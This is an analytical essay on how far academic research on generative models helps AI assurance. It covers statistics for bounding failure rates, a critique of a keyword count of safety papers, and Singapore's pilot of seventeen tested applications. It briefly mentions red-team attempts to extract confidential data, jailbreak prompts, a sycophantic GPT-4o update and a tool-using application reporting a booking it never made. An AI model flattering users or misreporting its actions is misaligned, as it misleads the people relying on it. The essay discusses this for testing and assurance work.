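# How useful academic research on generative models is to AI assurance

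## Generative models and what assurance has to show

A generative model learns a probability distribution over data such as text or images and produces new samples from it. Such models are at the core of chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, and of products that companies now sell to hospitals, law firms and banks. AI assurance uses evidence and argument to give other people justified confidence that such a product meets stated requirements in its context of use. Researchers publish thousands of papers a year on generative models, but assurers often complain that they find little in them to use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), by Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), gives one reason: much evaluation research has dealt with models, whereas people use products built on top of them. Judging the complaint requires knowing how the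 models work and what an assurer has to show.

### The model

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generative modelling as using a finite set of examples to fit a neural network so that its distribution, p(x), comes close to the unknown distribution of real data. Here x is one item of data, such as a sentence or an image. The usual method is maximum likelihood, in which engineers adjust the network's parameters to make the average log-probability of the training examples as high as possible. Lai and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between the two distributions, which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data. Training therefore pushes the model to cover whatever is in the data, including errors. The objective doesn't measure whether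 the model's output is true or suits the model's later use.

A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text of k tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The network therefore has to learn only a distribution over the next token given the tokens before it, and a user's question is simply part of those earlier tokens. Generation is a loop, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for newcomers. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model starts again. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "nodule" 0.6, "cyst" 0.3 and "mass" 0.1 after "the scan shows a small",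 the text continues with "nodule" six times in ten. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the same three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

This matters to an assurer because the same input can give different outputs on different runs, so one good answer shows little. The 0.6 is also a fact about wording, not about the patient. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that how developers train and run language models changes what these probabilities can mean, and that people should not treat them as the probabilities of events in the world.

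A diffusion model, a common kind of generative model for images, learns to reverse a fixed process that turns training examples into noise step by step. To generate an image, it starts from fresh noise and removes a little of it at each step.

### The application

A generative model p(x) is deployed as part of an application, which is the whole product, made up of the model and its prompts, data sources, filters, tools and users. The deployer is the organisation that puts the application into use and is responsible for it. For example, the deployer might be a hospital that wants short summaries of radiology reports for its ward doctors.

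The model alone can summarize a report, but it can leave something out or hallucinate, which means producing fluent output that is false or unsupported by its sources. The hospital's developers then add instructions, placed before every report, that tell the model to write at most eighty words for a ward doctor. The word limit can cause the model to omit an incidental finding, and editing one sentence of the instructions can change the summary of every later report. The doctors next ask for comparisons with earlier scans, so the developers add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application fetches documents and the model answers from them. The search can return an outdated report or another patient's, and the summary will then be wrong even if it is faithful to that document.

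Filters are programs that inspect inputs and outputs, for instance to stop personal data from leaking. A loose filter lets harmful content through, while one tuned strictly to block obscene text may blank out a report on a genital injury. Tools let the application act, for example by booking the follow-up scan that a report recommends. The application may then book the wrong scan or report a booking that it never made. Singapore AISI adds the case of a tool that returns malformed output or stops responding. Finally, a user such as a doctor may paste in half a report, or may stop opening the originals because the summaries have been good for months.

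The same fault takes different forms in different products. In Singapore AISI's example, a general-purpose model hallucinates a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot hallucinates a refund policy. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes the point with a humanoid robot, which endangers frail residents in a care home and maintenance staff in a factory, and needs different controls in each. For this reason, traditional safety engineering assesses a product in its context of use, though it is disputed whether safety is a property of models or of applications.

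### Claim, argument and evidence

The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Evidence is data, such as the results of tests, inspections or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers call the three together an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim concerns safety. In several industries, a regulator reads this case before approving a product. By design, the standard does not cover how to measure any particular property, and research on generative models could fill that gap.

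The argument is the easiest of the three parts to skip. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the example of hearing a knock at the door and concluding that your friend has very likely arrived, which follows only if you were expecting your friend at about that time. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called an assumption that links evidence to a claim in this way the warrant. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming assurance cases, also requires the evidence to discriminate between the claim and its alternatives. Even a flawless demonstration on ten easy reports would be almost no evidence that the hospital's summariser was excellent, because a mediocre one would do just as well.

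Tests are not enough for assurance either. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from audit because an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines how an organisation builds and runs the application. For the summariser, that would include who approves a change to the instructions and what happens when a doctor reports a missing finding.

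Random sampling also limits what engineers can claim about a system. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) remarks, in reviewing earlier work, that engineers cannot assure a system as either safe or unsafe when it draws its outputs from a distribution. In practice, they have to make a claim about a rate.

### How many clean cases

Suppose the hospital claims that its summariser misses a critical finding in fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports. This claim is still too vague. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in robots, says a deployment claim should name the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the tools and the operating conditions. The hospital should likewise specify the model and its instructions, and limit the claim to adult chest scans reported in English at this hospital.

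Let r be the true rate of misses. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on r after a test with no misses, the tester solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the largest r at which such a result still has a 5% chance. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To bring it down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases with no misses. The exact figure is 2,995, which the documentation of reliability, a Python library for engineers, gives for the same problem with mechanical parts. The bound no longer holds if there is a miss. A plan that allows for one miss needs about 4,700 cases, and the tester has to choose that plan before seeing results.

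The rule has been known in medicine for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe just because nobody has been harmed yet. A hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of 3%.

By the same rule, testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a software architect for driver-assistance systems who works to a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A test of that target would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years, so nobody will run it. For such claims engineers have to argue from the design, for instance by showing that no single fault can cause harm, and test results are only part of the evidence.

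Even the 3,000 cases provide as much evidence as they seem to only if certain conditions hold. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Each of these conditions is hard for the summariser to meet.

Independence means that, once the overall rate is known, a success or failure on one report carries no information about the next. Suppose the 3,000 reports came from 300 patients, ten from each, and the summariser tended to fail on all of a patient's reports or on none. The test would then contain roughly 300 independent observations, and the bound would be near 1 in 100. Running one report through the application ten times does not help, because it shows only how much sampling changes the output for that report.

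A representative test set has the same mix of reports as the application will handle in use. The simplest way to get one is to draw reports at random from the hospital's own stream, with its abbreviations, typing errors and unusual scanners. Singapore AISI asks testers to access the application as users do, with its filters and tools in place, and to test a medical documentation system on clinical summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. It also asks for deliberate edge cases for high-risk products. These help find faults, but unless testers count them separately, the sample is no longer representative and the 3/n rule doesn't apply.

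To score each report as a pass or a failure, somebody has to decide whether the summary missed a critical finding. If the reviewing doctors notice only nine in ten misses, a clean record on 3,000 reports supports a bound of 1 in 900 on the miss rate. The claim also counts reports that have no critical finding to miss. If one report in twenty contains a critical finding, 3,000 ordinary reports offer only 150 chances to miss one. A clean result still supports the claim as worded, but for patients with a critical finding it only bounds the miss rate at 3/150, or 2%. To show 1 in 1,000 for them, the hospital would need about 60,000 ordinary reports, or a way to collect 3,000 with critical findings.

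The probability must also stay constant, which is a problem for generative applications. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product, whereas updates to prompts, tools or the model can change an AI system after the assurer has gathered the evidence. If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital's 3,000 clean cases are about an application it no longer runs.

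### What research can supply

Few deployers have the resources to run such a test for every claim and every update, so published research would be valuable if it could reduce the testing needed. Academic research here means published, openly shared work, most of it from universities but some from company laboratories. University and company research overlap too much to separate. For example, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* has five authors, whose listed affiliations are Sony AI, OpenAI and Stanford University.

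Much of what this research offers an assurer comes as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU-Pro, for example, is a collection of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. A score's usefulness depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Social scientists call a quality such as reasoning a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure a construct directly, as one can measure height. The usual checks are indirect. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another, for example, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities. If construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, according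 to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks.

Not everything useful is a benchmark, however. Research also supplies theorems, detection methods and observations of people at work, and all of these can enter an assurance case if there is a sound warrant for them. Four questions bring out whether there is:

1. What does the assurer need to know?
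2. What quantity does the research supply?
3. What assumption links the two?
4. Does that assumption hold in use?

The hospital needs to know how often summaries miss critical findings. Papers on summarisation often report ROUGE, a score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Relying on ROUGE here assumes that summaries with high overlap seldom omit what matters. There is reason to doubt this, because a summary that copies an eighty-word reference but leaves out the six words about a lung nodule still contains more than 92% of the reference's words. The assumption might still hold if models that score well also keep the critical findings. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the scores with misses that doctors had marked on its own reports.

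## Which risks the papers study: a count of 9,439 publications

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) analyzed 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. By their count, only about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas of deployment such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

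Those percentages support only part of the assurers' complaint, and how much they support depends on the method of counting.

### How the count works

Most of the papers come from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. Strauss and colleagues searched its titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and omits work that appears only on company websites, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' own sites. They included research blog posts but left out system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model's risks and test results. Companies report much of their safety testing in system cards, so the count probably understates how much they publish on safety testing.

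Computer science papers can have dozens of authors at many institutions, and counting each paper in full for every institution would inflate the totals. Strauss and colleagues therefore used fractional authorship, which gives an institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. After this adjustment, the universities have 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Most of the drop from 9,439 is credit that goes to co-authors at other institutions.

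The researchers picked out the safety research in two steps. They first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a long list that included "safety" and "bias" but also "control", "evaluation" and "testing". About half the papers passed. They then used an OpenAI language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which cut the number to 1,178. The model also sorted each remaining paper into exactly one of eight categories, such as alignment (making a model behave as people intend), privacy and security, or testing and evaluation. The researchers don't report checking these labels against human judgments, and they name different OpenAI models for the job in different places.

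They used a cruder method to find the risk areas, searching for fixed words in the titles and abstracts of the whole sample, not only of the safety papers. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), the same team's summary for general readers, states that 96% of the companies' "safety" outputs deal only with concerns that come before deployment. Their numbers do not show this, because the other 4% is 67 of all 1,527 company papers on generative AI, and only 255 of the 1,527 are safety research.

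### What the papers cover

Strauss and colleagues give the following counts, adjusted for authorship. The last column shows the share of the papers in each row that they also classed as safety research.

| Risk area | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers | Also safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 | 38% |
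| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors, factual error | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce | advertisements, marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits, testing standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The 6% and the 4% are based on totals of 217 and 67 papers. These are slightly lower than the sums of the columns, presumably because a few papers fall under two headings. The preprint also gives two counts of university papers on medicine, 53 in its table and 57 in its text, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

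Universities clearly do more on medicine and misinformation. The whole sample has about 2.3 university papers for every company paper, but these two areas have about six. Finance has four, and universities are also a little ahead, relative to their output, on commerce and behaviour. On accuracy, which includes hallucination and is probably the row most deployers care about, the companies' share is twice the universities' (1.6% against 0.8%). This is enough to remove the universities' lead across the six rows other than medicine and misinformation, which together contain 114 university papers, or 3.2% of the universities' output, and 53 company papers, or 3.5% of the companies'.

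The last column of the table shows that only about a quarter of the medical papers and fewer than a fifth of the finance papers are safety research. A paper that presents a new model for hospital records would count under medicine even if it contained nothing on how the model fails. Applying the percentages row by row leaves a little over 110 papers that are about both a risk area and safety. They make up about 2% of the sample, which looks worse than the published figures, but also about one in six of all the safety papers, which looks much less like neglect. Both figures are rough, and which matters more depends on whether one thinks generative AI research in general ought to be about deployment.

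Strauss and colleagues report in a footnote that universities give a smaller share of their papers to safety and reliability than companies do, about 12% against 16%. Universities write more about areas of deployment instead. The data therefore do not support the view that academics look after safety while companies neglect it.

However, the 16% may partly reflect how the researchers collected the papers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 126 of the 1,527 company papers. Many of these come from the companies' websites, and some from an earlier dataset whose compilers were looking only for safety research. If all 126 were safety papers, the share for the other three companies would be about 9%, below the universities' share. The true figure must be somewhat higher, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether it exceeds the universities' share.

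The companies' safety research is mostly about alignment, testing and evaluation, while work on bias now comes mainly from universities. Very little of either group's work is about the parts of an application that surround the model. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the entire database. Judging by their titles, two are about advertisements on Google, one is about discussions in open-source software projects and one is about toxic content. Probably none of them would help a hospital decide how strictly to set the filter on its summariser.

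There are more papers on testing, but most cover testing before release. Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort these papers, and the results suggested that between 15% and 35% dealt substantially with what happens after deployment. Both models left many papers unsorted, so this range is little better than a guess. The researchers also criticise evaluations presented as testing models "in the wild", because their designers build them from known failures and have to label every item in advance. That objection is fair if the aim is to discover new hazards, but a deployer could still use such a test to check whether an old fault has come back after an update.

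### Who gets cited

The universities publish more than twice as many papers as the companies, but other researchers cite the companies' papers far more. The companies' papers have 119,845 citations, or 78 each on average, while the universities' papers have 78,858, or 22 each. Google DeepMind's papers alone have 69,453, more than those of the four most-cited universities combined. In a regression that controlled for topic, a company paper's odds of being among the 1% most cited were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

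A few papers can change these totals substantially. For example, the dataset lacks OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise the companies' total by about 11%, widening the gap further, and take OpenAI's from 17,709 to more than 30,000. Citations measure influence on other researchers, so an assurer can learn from them who sets the research agenda, but not whose results will help with a product.

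### The 2026 version

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the study, published in IEEE Access. Its abstract has the same sample, dates and headline counts as the preprint, so the 2026 date does not mean newer data. Some wording has changed, with the 1,178 papers now described as being about "AI risk and reliability" and the companies as "frontier" companies. The abstract also gives commercial pressure and concern about existential risk as reasons why attention to deployment has waned, an explanation found only in the body of the preprint. The main recommendation in both versions is to give outside researchers access to deployment data.

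### What the count leaves out

The search words are narrow. A study of summaries that omit lung nodules would count under medicine only if its title or abstract mentioned a hospital, a clinician or health insurance, because Strauss and colleagues do not list "patient", "radiology" or "diagnosis". They also leave out "factuality" and "faithfulness", which researchers often use when they write about hallucination. There is no category for education, and none for law apart from copyright. The search can also include papers wrongly, since one passing use of "financial" in an abstract is enough for a paper to count under finance.

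The comparison between universities and companies is therefore fragile. About 26 more company papers, over more than five years, would have brought the companies' share level with the universities', and a search using a different list of words could easily find that many. The finding that both shares are low is more reliable. A better list might double them, but it is hard to see how it could show that deployment is a main subject of this literature.

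The sample also has limits that matter to an assurer. Its six universities are all prominent American ones, so a study by a hospital in Leeds or Seoul that tested a chatbot on its own wards would appear only if it had a co-author at one of the eleven institutions. The sample excludes public bodies such as Singapore AISI. Companies may study deployment without publishing the results, and Strauss and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They found hardly any company work on the safety of AI agents, which act through tools with little supervision, but their sample ends in March 2025 and doesn't cover research published since.

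My main doubt about the inference is that even a perfect count of the papers on a topic is a poor measure of how useful they are. A method for bounding a small failure rate with fewer test cases would help deployers in every industry, but its abstract might contain none of the search words. The study also does not separate theoretical from applied research, as the team acknowledges in the AI Disclosures Project's summary, so it cannot show whether theory is crowding out applied work. Nor does it have a standard for how much research on deployment would be enough.

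Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, illustrates how loosely the number of papers on a risk is connected to their use. The behaviour row contains only 22 papers. Yet Strauss and colleagues list a 2023 paper which found that models favour agreeable answers over better ones, probably because they learn from human preferences. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that it was sycophantic. OpenAI then admitted, in a passage that the AI Disclosures Project quotes, that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy and that its research on related problems had not become part of the deployment process. The relevant finding had already been public for more than a year, so the episode is better evidence of a gap between research and release than of the gap in research the team takes it to show.

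### How often health-care studies use patient data

The data a study used is more informative than the words in its abstract, because a paper that mentions clinicians may still test nothing that a clinician does. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review in JAMA, examined 519 studies. Only 5% of them, or about 26, used data from real patient care, according to OpenEvidence's summary, *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. Almost 45% assessed medical knowledge, for instance with questions from licensing examinations, and another 19.5% dealt with diagnosis. Inside Precision Medicine reported that the investigators mentioned an earlier comparison between this kind of testing and certifying a car as roadworthy with a multiple-choice questionnaire. Administrative tasks such as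 writing prescriptions and generating billing codes, where a hospital might well start, received little attention, according to the review's preprint.

The 5% figure is dated. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* covered studies published between 1 January 2022 and 19 February 2024, according to its abstract, and both the models and their use in hospitals have changed a great deal since then. There are now enough safety evaluations for Matsuoka's *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* to review them systematically. That suggests interest has broadened somewhat, but it does not show that the share of studies with real patient data has risen.

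For the period it covers, the review is better evidence for the assurers' complaint than the keyword count is. An examination question gives the model a tidy description that contains everything it needs, so a high score does not show how often the model will fail on a hospital's own records. Running a model on last year's files shows how it handles realistic input, but not whether a doctor would have noticed an error.

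## What testers used on seventeen live applications in Singapore

The Global AI Assurance Pilot provides some evidence of what testers use on finished products, which counts of research papers do not show. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. They brought together 17 deployers of generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms, and the tests ran from March to May. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore.

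The organisers ran the pilot because they believed that most academic and industry work on testing looks at foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products, rather than whole applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the report on the pilot, presents it as an attempt to close this gap through practitioners' experience rather than academic research. The claim that researchers study the wrong thing was therefore a premise of the pilot, not one of its findings.

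The tests followed five ground rules. An application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, audio or video), and it had to be live or meant to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it, had to test the application and not just the model, and had to run technical tests rather than check the organisation's procedures. By AI Verify Foundation's count, nine of the applications were in production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. In 12 of the 17, a person was involved in the workflow.

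### Risks and test data

Each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it. They cited inaccurate, incomplete or fragile output for 15 applications, unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use for nine each, and reputational damage and unfair bias for five each. The specific concerns depended on the product. Checkmate, which checks suspicious messages for scams, worried that attackers would get its application to label a fraudulent message as authentic. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer-service chatbot to Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities.

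Accuracy was the leading concern, but only about 1% of the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted were about it. However, they used narrow search terms for accuracy.

The testers got their test data from four sources, and many used more than one for the same application:

| Source of test data | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual but harmless use | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of user for Changi Airport's chatbot and used a language model to help write their prompts |
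| Data made for the use case | 9 | Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot |
| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot disclose confidential designs and instructions |
| Benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety benchmarks on a health assistant |

The AI Verify Foundation's summary describes benchmarks as "rarely used", which is a little strong given that testers used them on five of the 17 applications. According to the Foundation, testers used them to test for general risks such as toxic content, data disclosure and security, but not to check answers drawn from a deployer's own documents.

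The difference arises because a benchmark needs an answer key that holds for every product it is used on. Such a key roughly exists for toxic content, because an application should not insult an ethnic group whoever deploys it. That key is still incomplete, and AIDX had to write attacks specific to Malaysia for Fourtitude's chatbot. There is no general key for a deployer's own documents. If a bank's chatbot has to tell staff how long to keep a client's file, the right answer is in the bank's policy, which the designers of a public benchmark have never seen and which may change next month. A model that does well on public factual questions can still fail because the application fetched last year's policy.

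The ground rules also required testers to run the benchmark's tasks on the application itself, not just cite the score that the underlying model had earned elsewhere. So testers took the questions from researchers and produced the results themselves. A year later, in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, similarly called open-source benchmarks and generic jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model past its safety rules) a useful starting point, but not enough. His firm sells customised tests, so he has an interest in saying this, but the problem of the answer key exists regardless.

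Finding or making suitable data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. According to AI Verify Foundation, most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two firms ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in 300 representative cases only puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

Testers don't always get this arithmetic right. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. Solving (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.0001 gives about 92,000. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%. The mistake isn't due to a shortage of research, since the correct formula is in statistics textbooks.

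### The hospital's summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, built an application that summarises colonoscopy reports and the related laboratory reports on tissue samples. It also recommends follow-up based on guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force, an expert body. The hospital hoped to deploy it widely without having a person verify every summary.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), staff enter the reports into a government platform called PAIR. Following a prompt, a fine-tuned version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, then extracts facts such as the number and size of polyps and writes a summary with a recommendation.

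The hospital had already tried an off-the-shelf summarisation metric from an open-source toolkit but was unsure whether it matched expert judgment. According to AI Verify Foundation, one reason for doubt is that such a metric may weight all the key claims in a report equally. A summary that gets 19 of 20 claims right would then score 95%, even if the one mistake was the number of polyps, which would make the whole summary useless.

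SoftServe, a digital consultancy, tested the steps inside the application as well as its final output:

1. The hospital changed its prompt so that the application also produced eight key facts in a fixed format that a program could read.
2. Hospital staff and medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports.
3. SoftServe's scripts compared the application's facts with the experts' facts.
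4. SoftServe wrote the guidelines as a Python program, which worked out the recommendation that followed from a given set of facts, and checked the application's recommendation.
5. Further scripts looked for contradictions, such as a report with no adenomas (a kind of polyp) but a size for the largest one.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but shared some observations. The most useful is that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. Suppose either many polyps or one large polyp is enough for an early return visit. A miscount wouldn't change the recommendation for a patient with both, but it could delay the visit for a patient with many small polyps. Testing only the recommendations would miss the error in the first patient's summary.

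SoftServe's program left out some edge cases in the guidelines, so some disagreements may have been the tester's error. The case study suggests that extracting facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. However, it describes the facts extracted one at a time as part of the reference set, so the comparison is weak evidence for the technique.

The work took about 30 hours. SoftServe and the hospital concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and wanted a rigorous way to calculate how many labelled cases they would need, as manufacturers do when they sample from a production line. When a test finds no errors, the 3/n rule already gives that number, but only if the reports are representative, and these were curated. The hospital also lacked the doctors' time to label more reports.

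### The anti-money-laundering assistant

Banks have to investigate alerts that a customer may be laundering money. Tookitaki sells software for this, including an assistant called FinMate. One part of FinMate writes a narrative of each alert, and the other is a chatbot that answers investigators' questions by calling analytical tools. The testing firm Resaro had no real client data, so it tested FinMate on synthetic alerts whose facts it knew.

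According to AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), the narrative test used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 that Resaro had deliberately corrupted, or perturbed. The chatbot received 300 queries. The main report describes the 100 perturbed items as "queries", but the case study lists them among the narrative samples, where the user asks nothing.

Resaro put nonsense values into empty fields, misspelled customers' names, broke date formats, gave people negative ages and made related fields contradict each other. These samples test whether the narrative stays accurate when the record contains errors, as real records often do.

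To score a narrative, Resaro used a language model to extract its facts and then wrote code to compare them with the known facts. The comparison gave two numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the stated facts that are correct, so invented facts lower it. Recall is the share of the known facts that the narrative correctly includes, so it falls when the narrative omits facts. If an alert has ten facts and the narrative states nine, eight of them correctly, precision is 8/9 and recall is 8/10.

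Some comparisons were simple checks of values such as amounts and dates. For wording, Resaro used term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF), which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. Each text becomes a list of weights, or vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely two such vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

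Scores range from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for identical texts. The phrases "sent 5,000 to Tan" and "sent 50,000 to Tan" share three of their four words and would score 0.75 if all words had equal weight, although one sum is ten times the other. The value checks are necessary to catch such differences.

To test for misuse, Resaro wrote queries that broke the rules, generated variations of them and checked whether the chatbot refused. The forbidden queries included requests for other customers' personal information and for tips on getting alerts closed automatically.

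Because Resaro chose the mix of errors, the perturbed samples can't be used to estimate how often FinMate would fail at a bank. It is also unclear what a correct narrative of a corrupted alert should say. Repeating a customer's negative age is faithful to the record, but an investigator would rather have a warning. The case study recommends telling the application explicitly how to handle such anomalies. The two companies spent about 150 hours on the test and roughly 290 Singapore dollars on computing and data, and some of their language model use was free. As at the hospital, labour made up nearly all the cost.

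### LLM judges

At the hospital and Tookitaki, language models only helped to extract facts, and ordinary code did the scoring. Many requirements are too loose to score with simple rules, such as whether an email to a bank's client is consistent with the bank's values or whether a translation reads well. For these, most testers used an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of another model or application. The tester gives the judge the user's question, the application's answer, a criterion and sometimes a reference answer, and asks for a verdict.

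AI Verify Foundation reports in its text that testers used model judges on 14 applications and human review on 13, but its table reverses the two figures. Testers used both methods a great deal, often together. The case for judges is mostly practical, because experts are expensive and busy, whereas a judge can score thousands of answers and continue after release. In another guest article, Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC adds that judges don't tire and that they capture tone better than older statistical measures do.

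He also lists their weaknesses. A judge's verdict depends heavily on the wording of its prompt, its reasoning is hard to audit, and it may favour answers from its own family of models, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments. The criterion can also be ambiguous. AI Verify Foundation warns that "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. A summary that calls a patient a smoker when the medical report doesn't mention smoking is faithful only in the second sense.

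Testers therefore calibrated their judges against human experts. Shahul E.S., a co-founder of Ragas, which makes evaluation software, describes the method in a third guest article. The team chooses one to three qualities to measure and decides whether each needs a pass or fail, a number or a ranking. Experts then review a sample of answers and write down the reasons for their verdicts, which the team compares with the judge's. Where the verdicts differ, the team uses the experts' reasons to improve the judge. Bates also recommends that experts check a smaller sample to ensure that the judge works as intended.

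The Foundation's report gives no rates of agreement between judges and experts, and a single rate would not be enough anyway. Let c be the share of bad answers that the judge catches and e the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is r, the judge will flag a share q of all answers:

q = r·c + (1 − r)·e

Suppose that r is 2%, c is 90% and e is 5%. The judge agrees with the experts on about 95% of answers, which sounds excellent, but it flags 6.7% of them, more than three times the true failure rate. A tester who knows c and e can correct for this:

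r = (q − e) / (c − e)

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way. Estimating c is the hard part. In a random sample of 100 answers with a 2% failure rate, experts would find about two bad ones, too few to show whether the judge catches 90% of failures or 50%. Calibration needs a sample with many more bad answers, which somebody has to find or make.

### Techniques that came from research

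Several of the testers' techniques have well-known academic origins, though the organisers do not trace them. Precision and recall come from research on information retrieval. So does inverse document frequency, which Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge proposed in 1972. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, most of them at American universities, did much to popularise LLM judges in 2023, when they found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time. Retrieval-augmented generation, which 13 of the 17 applications used, took its name from a 2020 paper by researchers at Facebook and two universities.

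Academic research was therefore relevant to these tests, even though little of it is about a particular deployment risk. The testers used its methods, which they could apply to their own data. Published findings about particular models were much less useful to them.

However, a method's academic origin doesn't validate a new use of it. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a model judge agreed with people about which of two answers was better. A bank cannot infer from this that a judge will recognise a breach of investment rules, so calibration has to be repeated for each application.

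### What the organisers did not see

IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so their report shows which techniques testers chose, but not how many faults each technique found or whether the findings changed any decision to release a product. LLM judges may have been popular because they worked well or because they were convenient.

The participants were volunteers, and some chose their own partners. Deployers who invite an outside tester are probably more careful than most. The testers also sell testing, which gives them a reason to emphasise how hard it is and how little a free benchmark can do. Ten of them used their own proprietary platforms, and some were reluctant to disclose their methods, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. These problems weaken the evidence on benchmarks less than the rest, because we don't have to rely on the testers to know that private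 documents have no answer key.

### From the pilot to accreditation

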